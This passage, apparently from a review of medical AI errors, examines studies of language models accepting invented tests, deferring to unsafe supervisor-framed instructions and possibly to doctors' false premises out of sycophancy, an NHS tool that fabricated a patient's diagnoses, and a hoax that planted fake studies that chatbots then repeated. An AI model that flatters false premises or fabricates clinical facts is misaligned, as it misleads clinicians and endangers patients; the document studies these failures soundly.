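A model could also fill gaps in its reasoning by settling on one diagnosis before the evidence justifies it. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* that models do this. They tested 21 models on 29 published cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. As each case unfolded in stages, the model first gave a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) and later chose tests, a final diagnosis and a treatment.

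The most widely reported result, a failure rate above 80%, was for the differential diagnosis. A Euronews headline, as listed by the AI-run news site The Slop, said that AI fails at "primary patient diagnosis" more than 80% of the time, which readers could easily take to mean the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues report that the models failed least often at the final diagnosis. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the press release from the researchers' institution, Mass General Brigham, says that every model got this diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information.

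Accounts also differ on whether every model failed this often. Rao and colleagues write that failure rates for differential diagnosis "often" exceeded 80%, while the press release and 2 Minute Medicine report rates that high for all the models.

The questions had several correct options, and under the strict scoring a model failed unless it included all of them and no wrong ones. Peter Attia MD, a medical website, puts accuracy on the differential at about 75% when partly correct answers earn credit. The two figures are compatible. If a question has six options and a model judges each correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right only $0.75^6$, or about 18%, of the time, so it fails about 82% of the questions. The strict scoring also affects the results for the final diagnosis, where Peter Attia MD reports failure rates of up to 40%.

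Rao and colleagues also combined the five kinds of question into a single score, PrIME-LLM, intended to penalise uneven performance. They plotted a model's accuracy in each category on five axes and divided the area of the resulting shape by that of a perfect model. With accuracies $a_1$ to $a_5$, this works out as

$$\text{score}=\frac{a_1a_2+a_2a_3+a_3a_4+a_4a_5+a_5a_1}{5}$$

A model with 85% in every category scores $0.85^2$, or 0.72. A model with 50% in one category and about 94% in the other four has the same average accuracy and scores 0.71, so the penalty for a serious weakness is tiny. The scores spread more widely than the accuracies, at 0.64 to 0.78 compared with 0.81 to 0.90, but squaring the accuracies would produce much of that spread. The results for each stage are more informative than the overall score.

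Rao and colleagues interpret those results as a sign that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". This may be true, but the failure rate doesn't show it, because a model fails whether it lists too many possibilities or too few. Counting the diagnoses each model proposed would help distinguish these cases.

The high accuracy on final diagnoses also suggests that any early commitment was usually reversible. The models' earlier answers stayed in the conversation, but even models with a poor initial list usually chose the correct final diagnosis. However, the models received the next findings whatever they had answered, while in practice a doctor who leaves a disease off the list may never order the test that would reveal it. Because the cases are public, the models may also have seen them during training.

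The study also does not compare models with doctors, who might also miss items on a list scored all-or-nothing. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off, and their newest models date from late 2025, so current systems may do better. Peter Attia MD also cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or beat physicians in six experiments. Its advantage was greatest in early emergency triage, when information is scarcest. This is hard to reconcile with a general inability to reason from incomplete information.

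In TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, Marc Succi, the senior researcher, compares a final diagnosis with full information to an open-book test. That seems fair, but a model with less information may omit a disease from its list without inventing any findings. To find gap-filling, researchers would need to check whether the models assumed findings they had not yet been given.

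### The same illness in the patient's own words

Models can also reach a different diagnosis because of how a patient tells the story. *Same Illness, Different Voice* calls this "narrative anchoring". The researchers took 1,000 exam cases from MedQA and had a model retell each as a clinical description, as an account by a patient under financial strain, and as an account framed by family, tradition and metaphor. A second model checked that each retelling kept every original fact. In a sample of 300 retellings, three physicians found no missing or altered facts.

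Twelve open models then answered the exam questions. Their average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinical description, 54.6% with the account of financial strain and 53.1% with the cultural account. All 12 did worse with both kinds of patient account, and the drop was not clearly smaller for the larger models, which had up to 24 billion parameters.

One patient had frontotemporal dementia, which often changes behaviour before memory. The clinical description stated that he had no hallucinations, and eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In the cultural account, the patient said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Given this account, eight of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. They seem to have treated the mention of spirits as a symptom, even though the patient denied seeing any.

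The patient accounts were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often added relevant details, such as a home remedy, so differences other than wording could also explain the drop in accuracy. The drop was about the same for long and short accounts, and it did not grow with the number of added details. In 84 cases, the account of financial strain happened to end with the full original case, word for word. Accuracy on these was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical description, so missing information can't explain the whole effect.

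The researchers generated the patient accounts with a setting that makes word choice more random. They did not generate clinical descriptions with the same setting, so its effect is untested, and they claim only that models are sensitive to these particular retellings. The accounts were also synthetic, and real patients may talk quite differently.

The drop in accuracy doesn't prove gap-filling, because nothing was missing for the models to fill in. They may have misread an unfamiliar account or been distracted by irrelevant parts of it. The later rewriting experiment supports this explanation. Part of the accuracy gap persisted after models rewrote the accounts in clinical language, but in an audited sample that remainder disappeared once the researchers allowed for facts that the rewrites had lost. Lost facts therefore explain the remaining errors better than invented ones do.

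A more direct test would be to ask each model to list the patient's symptoms before answering. If the list for the man with dementia included hallucinations, the model would have invented a finding. If the model correctly recorded that he had none but still chose Lewy body dementia, the error would be in its reasoning.

### Five tiers of support

A clinical note without inference would be nearly useless, since a diagnosis is itself an inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, by researchers at the scribe vendor Augnito, uses five tiers to separate legitimate inferences from fabrication. The examples below come from that paper.

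| Tier | In the transcript | In the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| 2b. Equivalent drug name | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning upper stomach pain, antacid use | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Speculated overreach | No family history | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
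| 5. Contradiction | Denies alcohol | Alcohol-related condition | Hallucinated |

These tiers underlie the gap described earlier between the literal judge (35.2% of claims flagged) and the lenient one (9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%). The researchers conclude that literal checking mostly measures a flaw in the evaluation. They also warn that training models against a literal judge could suppress useful clinical reasoning.

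The warning is reasonable, but much of the 26-point difference between the judges has little to do with reasoning. In one note, the researchers list ten claims that the literal judge flagged and the lenient one accepted. Five are rewordings, such as "lisinopril" for the brand name Zestril, which no clinician would call a hallucination. The other five are inferences or stock phrases. The researchers don't give this breakdown for all 100 consultations, so the share of claims that is really in dispute is unknown. The lenient judge also had reference material and could look for evidence in every section of the note, both of which would reduce false alarms even if inference remained forbidden.

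The dispute over tier 3 affects how to read other studies. Xie and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 27.1% in consent forms, but they counted plausible inferences as hallucinations. Augnito's judge might accept many of those inferences, which would lower the rate for the same forms.

### The lenient standard applied to one note

The researchers publish one full consultation alongside the note a model wrote from it. A man has had burning stomach pain for three weeks. He takes ibuprofen almost daily, and his father had stomach problems, possibly ulcers. The doctor presses on his abdomen, finds it tender, orders tests and prescribes a drug that reduces stomach acid.

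The note describes the patient as "Alert, in no acute distress". The lenient judge accepts this, although its instructions require normal vital signs and the transcript doesn't include any vital signs. To accept the description, the judge had to assume they were normal, so it made the same kind of unsupported assumption it was supposed to detect.

The phrase is probably true. The man answers questions clearly, which is good evidence that he is alert, and he describes his pain calmly. But being probably true is a poor reason to record something as an observation. Suppose that five in every 100 clinic patients look distressed and that doctors never say so aloud. A scribe that writes "in no acute distress" in every note will be right 95% of the time, but the next doctor will learn nothing from the phrase, since the chance that the patient looked distressed is 5% with or without it. The phrase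 is informative if the doctor writes it only after looking at the patient.

Doctors also use stock phrases, sometimes from templates and without much thought, which weakens the case for holding software to a higher standard than people. But a doctor who was in the room can notice that a phrase is wrong, while a model working from the transcript cannot detect the error.

Other parts of the note raise similar problems:

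| The note | The transcript | Wording that keeps the difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Peptic ulcer disease" | The doctor says that a bacterium "can cause ulcers" and orders a test, but names no diagnosis | "Possible peptic ulcer, tests pending" |
| "15 pack-year history" | He smoked for about 15 years | "Smoked for about 15 years, amount not stated" |
| "Consider gastroenterology referral" | Nobody mentions a referral | A suggestion to the doctor, outside the Plan |

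The diagnosis is a sensible inference, but the note omits the "likely" used in the five tiers' example. His symptoms also fit an irritated stomach lining without an ulcer. If the record lists "peptic ulcer disease" without qualification, a later reader may assume that someone confirmed it.

The note adds a missing fact to his smoking history in what looks like a conversion of units. One pack-year means smoking a pack of 20 cigarettes a day for a year, so "15 pack-year" assumes that he smoked exactly a pack a day. The number affects whether he qualifies for lung cancer screening, which US guidelines recommend from the age of 50 for people with at least 20 pack-years who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. He quit ten years ago, and the note gives his age as 54, which may have come from his chart since nobody mentions it in the conversation. He would qualify if he had smoked 27 or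 more cigarettes a day, but he doesn't with the 15 pack-years recorded in the note.

Evaluators apply very different standards to referrals like this one. Ontario's auditor general counted nonexistent referrals as hallucinations, while Augnito's lenient judge accepts this one because guidelines support a referral if symptoms persist. The cases are not identical, because "consider" is weaker than saying the doctor has referred the patient. But a Plan should record what the doctor decided, and this doctor made no decision about a referral.

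The example also gives little evidence that the lenient judge catches real fabrications. The researchers list two claims that both judges rejected, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the published note.

### Keeping observation, inference and verification apart

Making each inference visible may matter more than deciding whether it is acceptable. In the opinion piece *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, the physician Bahamonde (2026) argues that a medical note separates what someone observed, inferred or verified, and that AI blurs these distinctions. She adds that unverified does not mean false. In the published consultation, the doctor observed the tenderness and the model inferred the ulcer. The penicillin allergy rests on the patient's memory of a rash years ago and no test has verified it, but the doctor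 should still take it seriously.

This suggests a stricter rule than Augnito's. A model may infer a conclusion from the facts in the transcript if it marks it as an inference, but it should never infer an observation. "Possible ulcer" would be allowed, but "in no acute distress" and "lungs clear" would not unless the doctor had said something to that effect. The rule would also bar the model from inferring the doctor's decisions, since a guideline can show what a doctor ought to do but not what this doctor chose.

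Some companies already keep part of this distinction. Abridge, another scribe vendor, classifies a claim as "directly supported" if it is explicit in the transcript, puts reasonable inferences in a separate category, and grades clinical severity separately. A hospital using this scheme could decide how much inference to accept, which a single hallucination rate doesn't allow. Yaroslav Dokuchaev, who runs DICO by Expert Radiotech, argues in For The Record that trust depends on knowing which parts of a record AI generated and which parts a clinician verified.

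The main drawback is that labeling every phrase would make notes longer, and doctors might stop reading the labels. Paraphrases and equivalent drug names don't need labels, so they could be limited to inferences that would change a diagnosis or treatment.

Labels would also preserve the inferences that Augnito's researchers rightly defend. The published note includes a plan for treatment without penicillin if the bacterial test is positive. The doctor never said this, but the usual treatment includes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient reported an allergy. A literal checker would delete the sentence, and the lenient one would leave it in the Plan as though the doctor had thought of it. If the sentence were labeled as a suggestion, it would warn the doctor about the allergy without recording a decision the doctor hadn't made.

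## How the errors combine and spread

A false detail in a clinical text can lead to further errors, because a model may explain it, reason from it or copy it into the next document. The detail may come from a mistaken user, a misheard word or another model's guess.

### Explaining a test that does not exist

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group with a medical school, wrote 300 patient cases and put one invented disease, symptom or test into each. They published the experiment in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the models first reviewed the cases without extra guidance, then with a one-line caution in the prompt that the information might be inaccurate.

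Without the caution, the six models accepted the invented detail in 50% to 82.7% of cases, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). The caution lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. If its 53% was the lowest rate without the caution, the range should not start at 50%, so the two figures may come from different sets of runs. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, says the caution cut the errors nearly in half, but the average fell by only a third, although GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half.

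Lowering the temperature made no real difference. This setting controls how much randomness the software uses when it picks the next token. At temperature $T$, a token with an original probability of $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a single token decides whether the model explains an invented test (66% probability) or questions it (34%). Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the probability of an explanation to 79%. A lower temperature helps only if the model was already more likely to question the test. The result suggests that most of these errors were not chance samples that a rerun would correct.

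Similar details can enter real records by accident. Medical Economics mentions typos, misheard symptoms and errors copied forward from older notes. If speech recognition turns the name of a real test into a meaningless word, the model writing the note receives much the same input as the models in the experiment.

The 66% still isn't an estimate of how often models hallucinate in practice, because every case contained a trap. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five models' orthodontic advice, makes the same point about its own results. However, only 45 of its 100 questions contained something fabricated, and it reports the results for the other 55 separately. That design is better for estimating ordinary risk, because the traps can't inflate the rate for the 55 natural questions.

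### Deference and gap-filling in one reply

The Mount Sinai researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. Imagine that a doctor describes the woman with the ramipril cough, adds that she had a positive "Tellman test", which does not exist, and asks for an interpretation. Four possible replies would score as follows:

| Reply | Score | Error under the definitions used here |
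|---|---|---|
| "I don't know of a Tellman test. Could you check the name?" | Pass | None |
| Blames ramipril and ignores the test | Pass | Leaves the doctor's mistake uncorrected |
| "Six weeks of dry cough, Tellman test positive" | Hallucination | Repeats a false statement from the source |
| "A positive Tellman test indicates inflamed airways" | Hallucination | Also invents what the test means |

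The last reply contains narrative completion, because the doctor's message doesn't explain the test and the model supplies the kind of meaning such tests usually have. The third reply is faithful to the message and adds nothing. The published rate counts both kinds of reply, so it overstates how often models filled a gap. The overstatement may be small, because Mount Sinai reports that models that weren't given the caution routinely elaborated on the invented detail.

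Both replies accept that the test exists, possibly out of sycophancy, but the experiment can't show that this is the reason. A model may be able to identify the premise as false and still go along with it, as models did with the drug names in *When helpfulness backfires*. Or it may be unable to distinguish an invented test from a real one that rarely appears in its training data. Medicine has many tests and syndromes named after people, so a doctor could plausibly know of one that the model can't recognise.

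Two further runs would help to separate these explanations. In the first, the model would be asked directly whether there is a Tellman test. If it answers no but explains the test when it appears in a case, lack of knowledge can't be the cause. The second would present the same result without attributing it to the doctor. If the model then questions the test more often, the doctor's authority made a difference.

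The caution contains no medical information, so it could not have taught the models which details were false. Where it changed a reply, the model was probably already able to doubt the detail but did not do so by default. That failure could account for about a third of the errors. The caution might also make models doubt tests that are real but uncommon, which can only be checked with cases that contain no invented detail.

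A newer Mount Sinai experiment comes closer to isolating deference because its prompts contained no invented fact for the models to explain. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* describes how 20 open-weight models responded to unsafe instructions in 601 cases. According to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*, one instruction was to skip recommended blood tests to reduce workload, and the researchers could present it as urgent or as a supervisor's order. The models chose a potentially harmful action in 16.6% of responses, and in 10.1% when the prompt included a short safety reminder.

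These models chose from a list of actions, so they had no gap in a text to fill. Some of their harmful choices may have been ordinary mistakes, but the framing and the reminder both concern obedience. Subtracting 16.6% from 66% would not isolate the share due to gap-filling, because the two experiments used different models, cases and tasks.

### False premises in step-by-step reasoning

A model that reasons step by step builds each step on the ones before it. If the first step accepts the Tellman test, the later steps rely on its positive result, and a long, orderly argument can end in a wrong diagnosis.

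*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* reports some evidence for this. The study tested 15 models, seven of which reasoned explicitly, on 131 medical prompts that had produced hallucinations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then used an automated detector to classify the errors.

| Share of responses with | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 68.7% | 64.7% |
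| Faulty logic | 26% | 22% |
| Neglected or distorted context | 20% | 15.6% |
| Wrong or invented citations | 20% | 15.4% |
| Unsafe recommendations | 12.2% | 14% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 7.6% | 10.5% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning carries early false premises forward. This would explain the extra errors in logic and context, but they compared different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning. Two of the seven reasoning models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, had rates of 80.2% and 77.4%, while the other five averaged 64.7%, the same as the models without reasoning. The overall four-point difference could therefore reflect something about those two related models. It is also harder to interpret because the detector misclassified about 18% of responses in its own validation test.

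In the Med-HALT results described earlier, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated less when prompted to reason step by step. This is a better comparison because the model stayed the same, although it covers only one model. Some Med-HALT tasks contain a false premise, so reasoning can evidently expose false premises as well as spread them.

Extra reasoning steps may make an answer longer and seemingly more rigorous but add little checking if the model stops questioning a premise it accepted at the first step. Suppose that a model reasons in ten steps and has a 5% chance of noticing a false premise at each. Its chance of noticing by the end is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If accepting the premise at the first step cuts the chance to 1% at each later step, the total is only $1-0.95\times0.99^9$, or about 13%.

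On this evidence, reasoning probably reduces hallucination in at least some models, but doctors shouldn't assume that a model checked its starting facts just because its reasoning is detailed. Researchers could test this directly by inserting one false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning and comparing its answers with and without that sentence.

### From a draft to a treatment

A false statement can also spread from one document to the next. The published note about the man with burning stomach pain recorded "Peptic ulcer disease", although his doctor had only ordered tests. The rest of the following route is invented:

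| Stage | Entry | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | "Peptic ulcer disease" | The model turns a possibility into a diagnosis |
| Signed note | The same words | The diagnosis now appears under the doctor's name |
| Problem list | Peptic ulcer | The entry omits the symptoms and the pending tests |
| Hospital summary, two years later | "History of peptic ulcer disease" | The diagnosis looks long established |
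| Treatment | No aspirin after a heart attack | A doctor tries to avoid a bleeding ulcer |

Comparing each text with its source would reveal the error only in the draft. The hospital summary matches the problem list, so an audit of summaries would count it as correct. The hallucination rates in the studies above therefore count an error once, when a model introduces it, and do not measure how many later documents repeat it. Correcting the original note may not correct the copies.

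Several people may read the statement along the way, but their checks add less protection when they all tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that four readers each have a 25% chance of catching any error. About 32% of errors then survive all four readings. If instead half the errors are obvious, with a 50% chance of being caught by each reader, and half are so plausible that nobody questions them, the first reader still catches 25% of errors on average, but 53% survive all four readings. Nearly all the survivors are plausible errors, and a gap filled with a typical detail is likely to be one of them.

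A second Mount Sinai experiment, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, suggests that a model summarising the record would have difficulty noticing a false entry. The researchers asked models to identify false information in real discharge summaries to which they had added one false recommendation, in health myths collected from Reddit, and in short clinical scenarios they had written. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of prompts based on discharge summaries, compared with 8.9% of those based on Reddit.

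(Accounts of the study's size differ. Dennstädt and a commentary on the website of the University of Nebraska Medical Center give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives nine models and more than a million.)

Klang attributes the difference to style, arguing that a claim's wording affects these models more than its accuracy does. Style may explain part of the difference, but the claims differed too. One discharge summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which is easy to mistake for harmless advice. Common myths, by contrast, have often been corrected in print, and the models may have seen those corrections in training. A fair test of style would put the same false claim into both kinds of text.

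The comparison of framings is more informative because it changed the wording around each claim. Models accepted more false claims when a sentence said that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. Saying that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. A doctor's signature under an AI draft could add authority in the same way as the clinician's confirmation, although the experiment did not test signatures.

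GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims in this experiment, compared with 53% in the earlier one. Both the claims and the task were different. The models had to interpret a case in the earlier experiment and look for mistakes in this one. A model that can spot a false entry when told to look for mistakes may still copy it when told to write a summary.

### A false diagnosis and a screening letter

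In London, a healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening after a false entry appeared in his patient record, though he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025) describes the case in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, published by Fortune, which reviewed the man's records.

The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around that time, a summary labelled as the work of Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, was added to his GP's records. It described chest pain and breathlessness from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease" and listed type 2 diabetes and several drugs with doses, but did not mention tonsillitis. It named the hospital as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

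The practice required a person to review each summary. According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, the reviewer noticed the mistakes and began to correct them, but was distracted and saved the original version. The man was then sent the screening letter. The day after he opened it, a nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them found the summary in his notes.

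The summary probably led to the letter, as Nolan presumes, but this is not confirmed. The link is plausible because a screening service needs a list of people recorded as having diabetes, and Annie suggests diagnostic codes as well as summaries.

The cause of the false summary is less clear. The invented address looks like text from a template or a sample document. The model may never have received the hospital's letter and may have written a typical one instead, as models do with missing images. Or the software may have attached a demonstration document to a real patient, in which case the model may have summarised it faithfully. Anima Health did not answer Fortune's questions about the case.

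Noble called the incident a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Fortune that such errors are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. These explanations are compatible, but human error alone is incomplete, because the false entry required both a bad AI draft and a failed correction.

The patient was in some ways lucky that the summary was so wrong. Diabetes and heart disease are surprising in a healthy man of his age, and he could tell the nurse that he had neither. The same entry would look ordinary for a man of 70 with high blood pressure, who might also assume that a doctor had diagnosed him and forgotten to say so. One case can't show how often this happens, and the errors people notice are probably easier to recognise than the ones they miss.

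### A disease invented for chatbots to find

False statements can also reach models through published text. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and attributed it to screen use and eye rubbing. The team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, a site for papers that have not yet passed peer review. Tangermann notes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that both have since been removed.

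A careful reader would have seen through the hoax. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* explains that the team also made up the researchers' names and affiliations, and credited the funding to the "University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad". Chatbots still presented the disease as real, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry whose text is AI-generated. Osmanovic Thunström, interviewed in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, sees the result as evidence of problems in how people train these systems.

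Unlike the invented tests in the Mount Sinai cases, bixonimania had a source in two fake studies. A chatbot that blames the condition on screens may be repeating their false claim, but if it adds a treatment that neither study mentions, it has invented something. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that chatbots elaborated on the condition and told users to see an ophthalmologist. That advice is hard to classify, because a chatbot might give it for almost any eye complaint. Researchers could separate repetition from invention by checking each statement in a reply against the two studies.

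Deference can't explain every case. According to Smithsonian Magazine, ChatGPT could suggest bixonimania to a user who described only sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. The user had not mentioned the disease, so the model had no belief to agree with. It must have drawn on the planted text, or something derived from it, through its training data or a web search. Removing a paper to correct the error can keep a search tool from finding it, but does not change a model that has already learned from it.

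The experiment demonstrates half of a possible loop, in which errors pass from published text to a chatbot. To complete the loop, a writer only has to publish a chatbot's answer without checking it. The invented references in ChatGPT's medical papers are the sort of error that could get through. A later model might then encounter the disease in several sources and count them as independent confirmation, although all of them came from the same two studies.

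Bixonimania is no longer a good test of whether chatbots accept false claims in their sources. News coverage now describes it as a hoax, so a model can give the right answer by repeating the coverage, and a new test would need a different invented disease.

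## Who catches the errors

The clinician who signs an AI-drafted note is often the only person who checks it. At Asgari and colleagues' rate of 1.47% hallucinated sentences, the formula given earlier for independent errors puts the chance of at least one hallucination in a 30-sentence note at about 36%. About 44% of the hallucinations were major, so major ones made up roughly 0.65% of sentences. The probability that the note contains at least one major hallucination is

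$$1-(1-0.0065)^{30}\approx 0.18$$

Real errors tend to cluster, so the true shares are probably lower, and newer models may do better. But rare errors are hard to catch in review, because it is difficult to stay suspicious of text that is nearly always right. At these rates, a doctor reads about 68 sentences for every hallucination and about 155 sentences, or five notes, for every major one.

The errors are also hard to spot. In the draft for the woman with the ramipril cough, "5 mg" is a common dose in a fluent sentence. "History typical of a chest infection" agrees with what the doctor already believes, so she has no reason to question it. "Lungs clear" appears in so many notes that she may skim past it, although she is the one person who could remember not listening to the chest. The most harmful error may be an omission. The draft doesn't mention that the woman started ramipril two months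 ago, which is the best clue to the cause of her cough.

### How often clinicians catch errors

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They did about as well on omissions as on false statements.

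These physicians did not have the source document. A doctor checking a note on her own consultation may do better because she remembers some of it. Other published catch rates reach 92%, but Fox and colleagues attribute the higher rates to easier tasks.

If a doctor catches 30% of major hallucinations, the share of signed notes with at least one falls only from 18% to about 13%, but if she catches 90%, it falls to about 2%.

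*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that speech recognition often leaves a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which a reader can spot without knowing what the patient said. An LLM tends to turn the same mistake into a sensible sentence, which is harder to spot. Careful review also takes time. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or an hour and a half for 20 patients.

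### Automation bias

Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

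| Readers' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is larger than the harm from the wrong suggestions, because the right ones probably improved accuracy. A fair estimate of the harm would compare the last column with the same radiologists' accuracy without suggestions. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

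A rating is also much simpler than a clinical note. Fluent text might worsen automation bias by conveying more confidence than is warranted, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, along with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations they could choose to consult. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group was shown a traffic light and a numerical rating of the advice, averaged from three different models. Its diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

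If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, it was about 15 points in those cases. The physicians without the warnings could evidently have done better with the same medical knowledge. But both groups saw the same errors, so the result measures the value of a warning, not the harm done by wrong advice. Measuring that harm requires a group that receives only correct advice, as in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, required every physician to train first in prompting an LLM and evaluating its output, which makes unfamiliarity with the tool a less likely explanation for poor scores.

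Doctors who gain most from a model may also be least able to notice its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from an LLM helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. This benefit was much smaller when the model's output was biased. This fits the mammogram results, in which wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers most.

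None of these experiments isolated the sycophantic case, in which the wrong advice repeats the doctor's own opinion. That error is probably harder to catch, because the doctor sees no disagreement that might prompt a second look.

### Checking each claim against the source

An LLM judge can check every note without getting tired. One common method splits the text into separate claims, looks for evidence for each in the source, and labels the claim as supported or not. Applied to the ramipril draft, it might produce this:

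| Claim in the draft | Transcript | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dry cough for six weeks | The patient says so | Supported |
| Takes ramipril | The patient says so | Supported |
| The dose is 5 mg | Nobody mentions a dose | Unsupported |
| Lungs clear | Nobody mentions the chest examination | Unsupported |
| History typical of a chest infection | The doctor says she has a chest infection | Depends on the judge |

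Splitting the sentence about ramipril into two claims matters because a judge that checks it whole may find the drug in the transcript and miss the dose. The last verdict depends partly on how much inference the judge's instructions allow. The check can't catch the speech recognition errors described earlier.

Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, developed a way to train judges without physician-labelled examples. In their method, MedVAL, a model writes two texts from the same source, one clean and one with errors of a chosen severity $\delta$: 0 (no risk), 0.33 (low), 0.67 (moderate) or 1 (high). A second model grades both texts on the same scale. If the clean text gets grade $g_c$ and the other gets $g_e$, their agreement is

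$$1-\frac{g_c^2+(g_e-\delta)^2+(g_e-g_c-\delta)^2}{6}$$

MedVAL trains the judge only on examples with an agreement score of at least 0.9. Suppose the requested severity is 0.67 and the grader correctly gives the clean text 0. If it gives the text with errors 0.33, one level too low, the agreement is 0.96 and the example is kept. If it finds no errors in that text, the agreement is 0.85 and the example is dropped. The filter therefore removes only large disagreements. GPT-4o normally both wrote and graded the texts, so the filter would also miss mistakes that it made consistently in both roles.

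To test the judges, 12 physicians graded 840 LLM-written texts, including medication advice, radiology summaries and consultation notes. The judges had to separate texts safe to use from those that needed expert review or a rewrite. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of flags that were correct, rose from 66% to 83% after training.

Most of that gain came from one very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which rose from 15% to 81%. The other four models rose from an average of 79% to 83%. GPT-4o got no better at this task. After training, it caught fewer unsafe texts (79.2%, down from 83.5%) but passed more safe ones (90.6%, up from 86.1%). MedVAL's main benefit seems to be helping a small model, which a hospital could run on its own computers, come close to a large commercial one.

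A reviewer would still have work to do at these rates. If 18 of 100 notes contain a major error and the trained GPT-4o performs as it did in the test, it would flag about 14 of the 18 and miss four. It would also flag about eight of the 82 notes without a major error, so more than a third of its flags would be false alarms. Performance on ordinary notes could be worse, because the researchers had asked for errors in most of the test texts, and deliberate errors may be easier to find.

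Aali and colleagues report that GPT-4o was not inferior to a single physician, within a margin of five points. The comparison used only the 90 texts that several physicians had graded. It is also more informative about false statements than about omissions, because fabricated claims made up 45.7% of the errors and missing claims 14.0%.

### Why judges miss omissions

Fox and colleagues tested omissions separately. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 copies they had removed a fact, and in 202 they had added or altered something. A judge with access to the transcript scored both notes, and its result for each kind of error was

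$$P(\text{flawed note scores lower})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$$

A perfect judge gets 1, while one that guesses or gives every note the same score gets 0.5. Eight judge designs got 0.79–0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50–0.63 on omissions.

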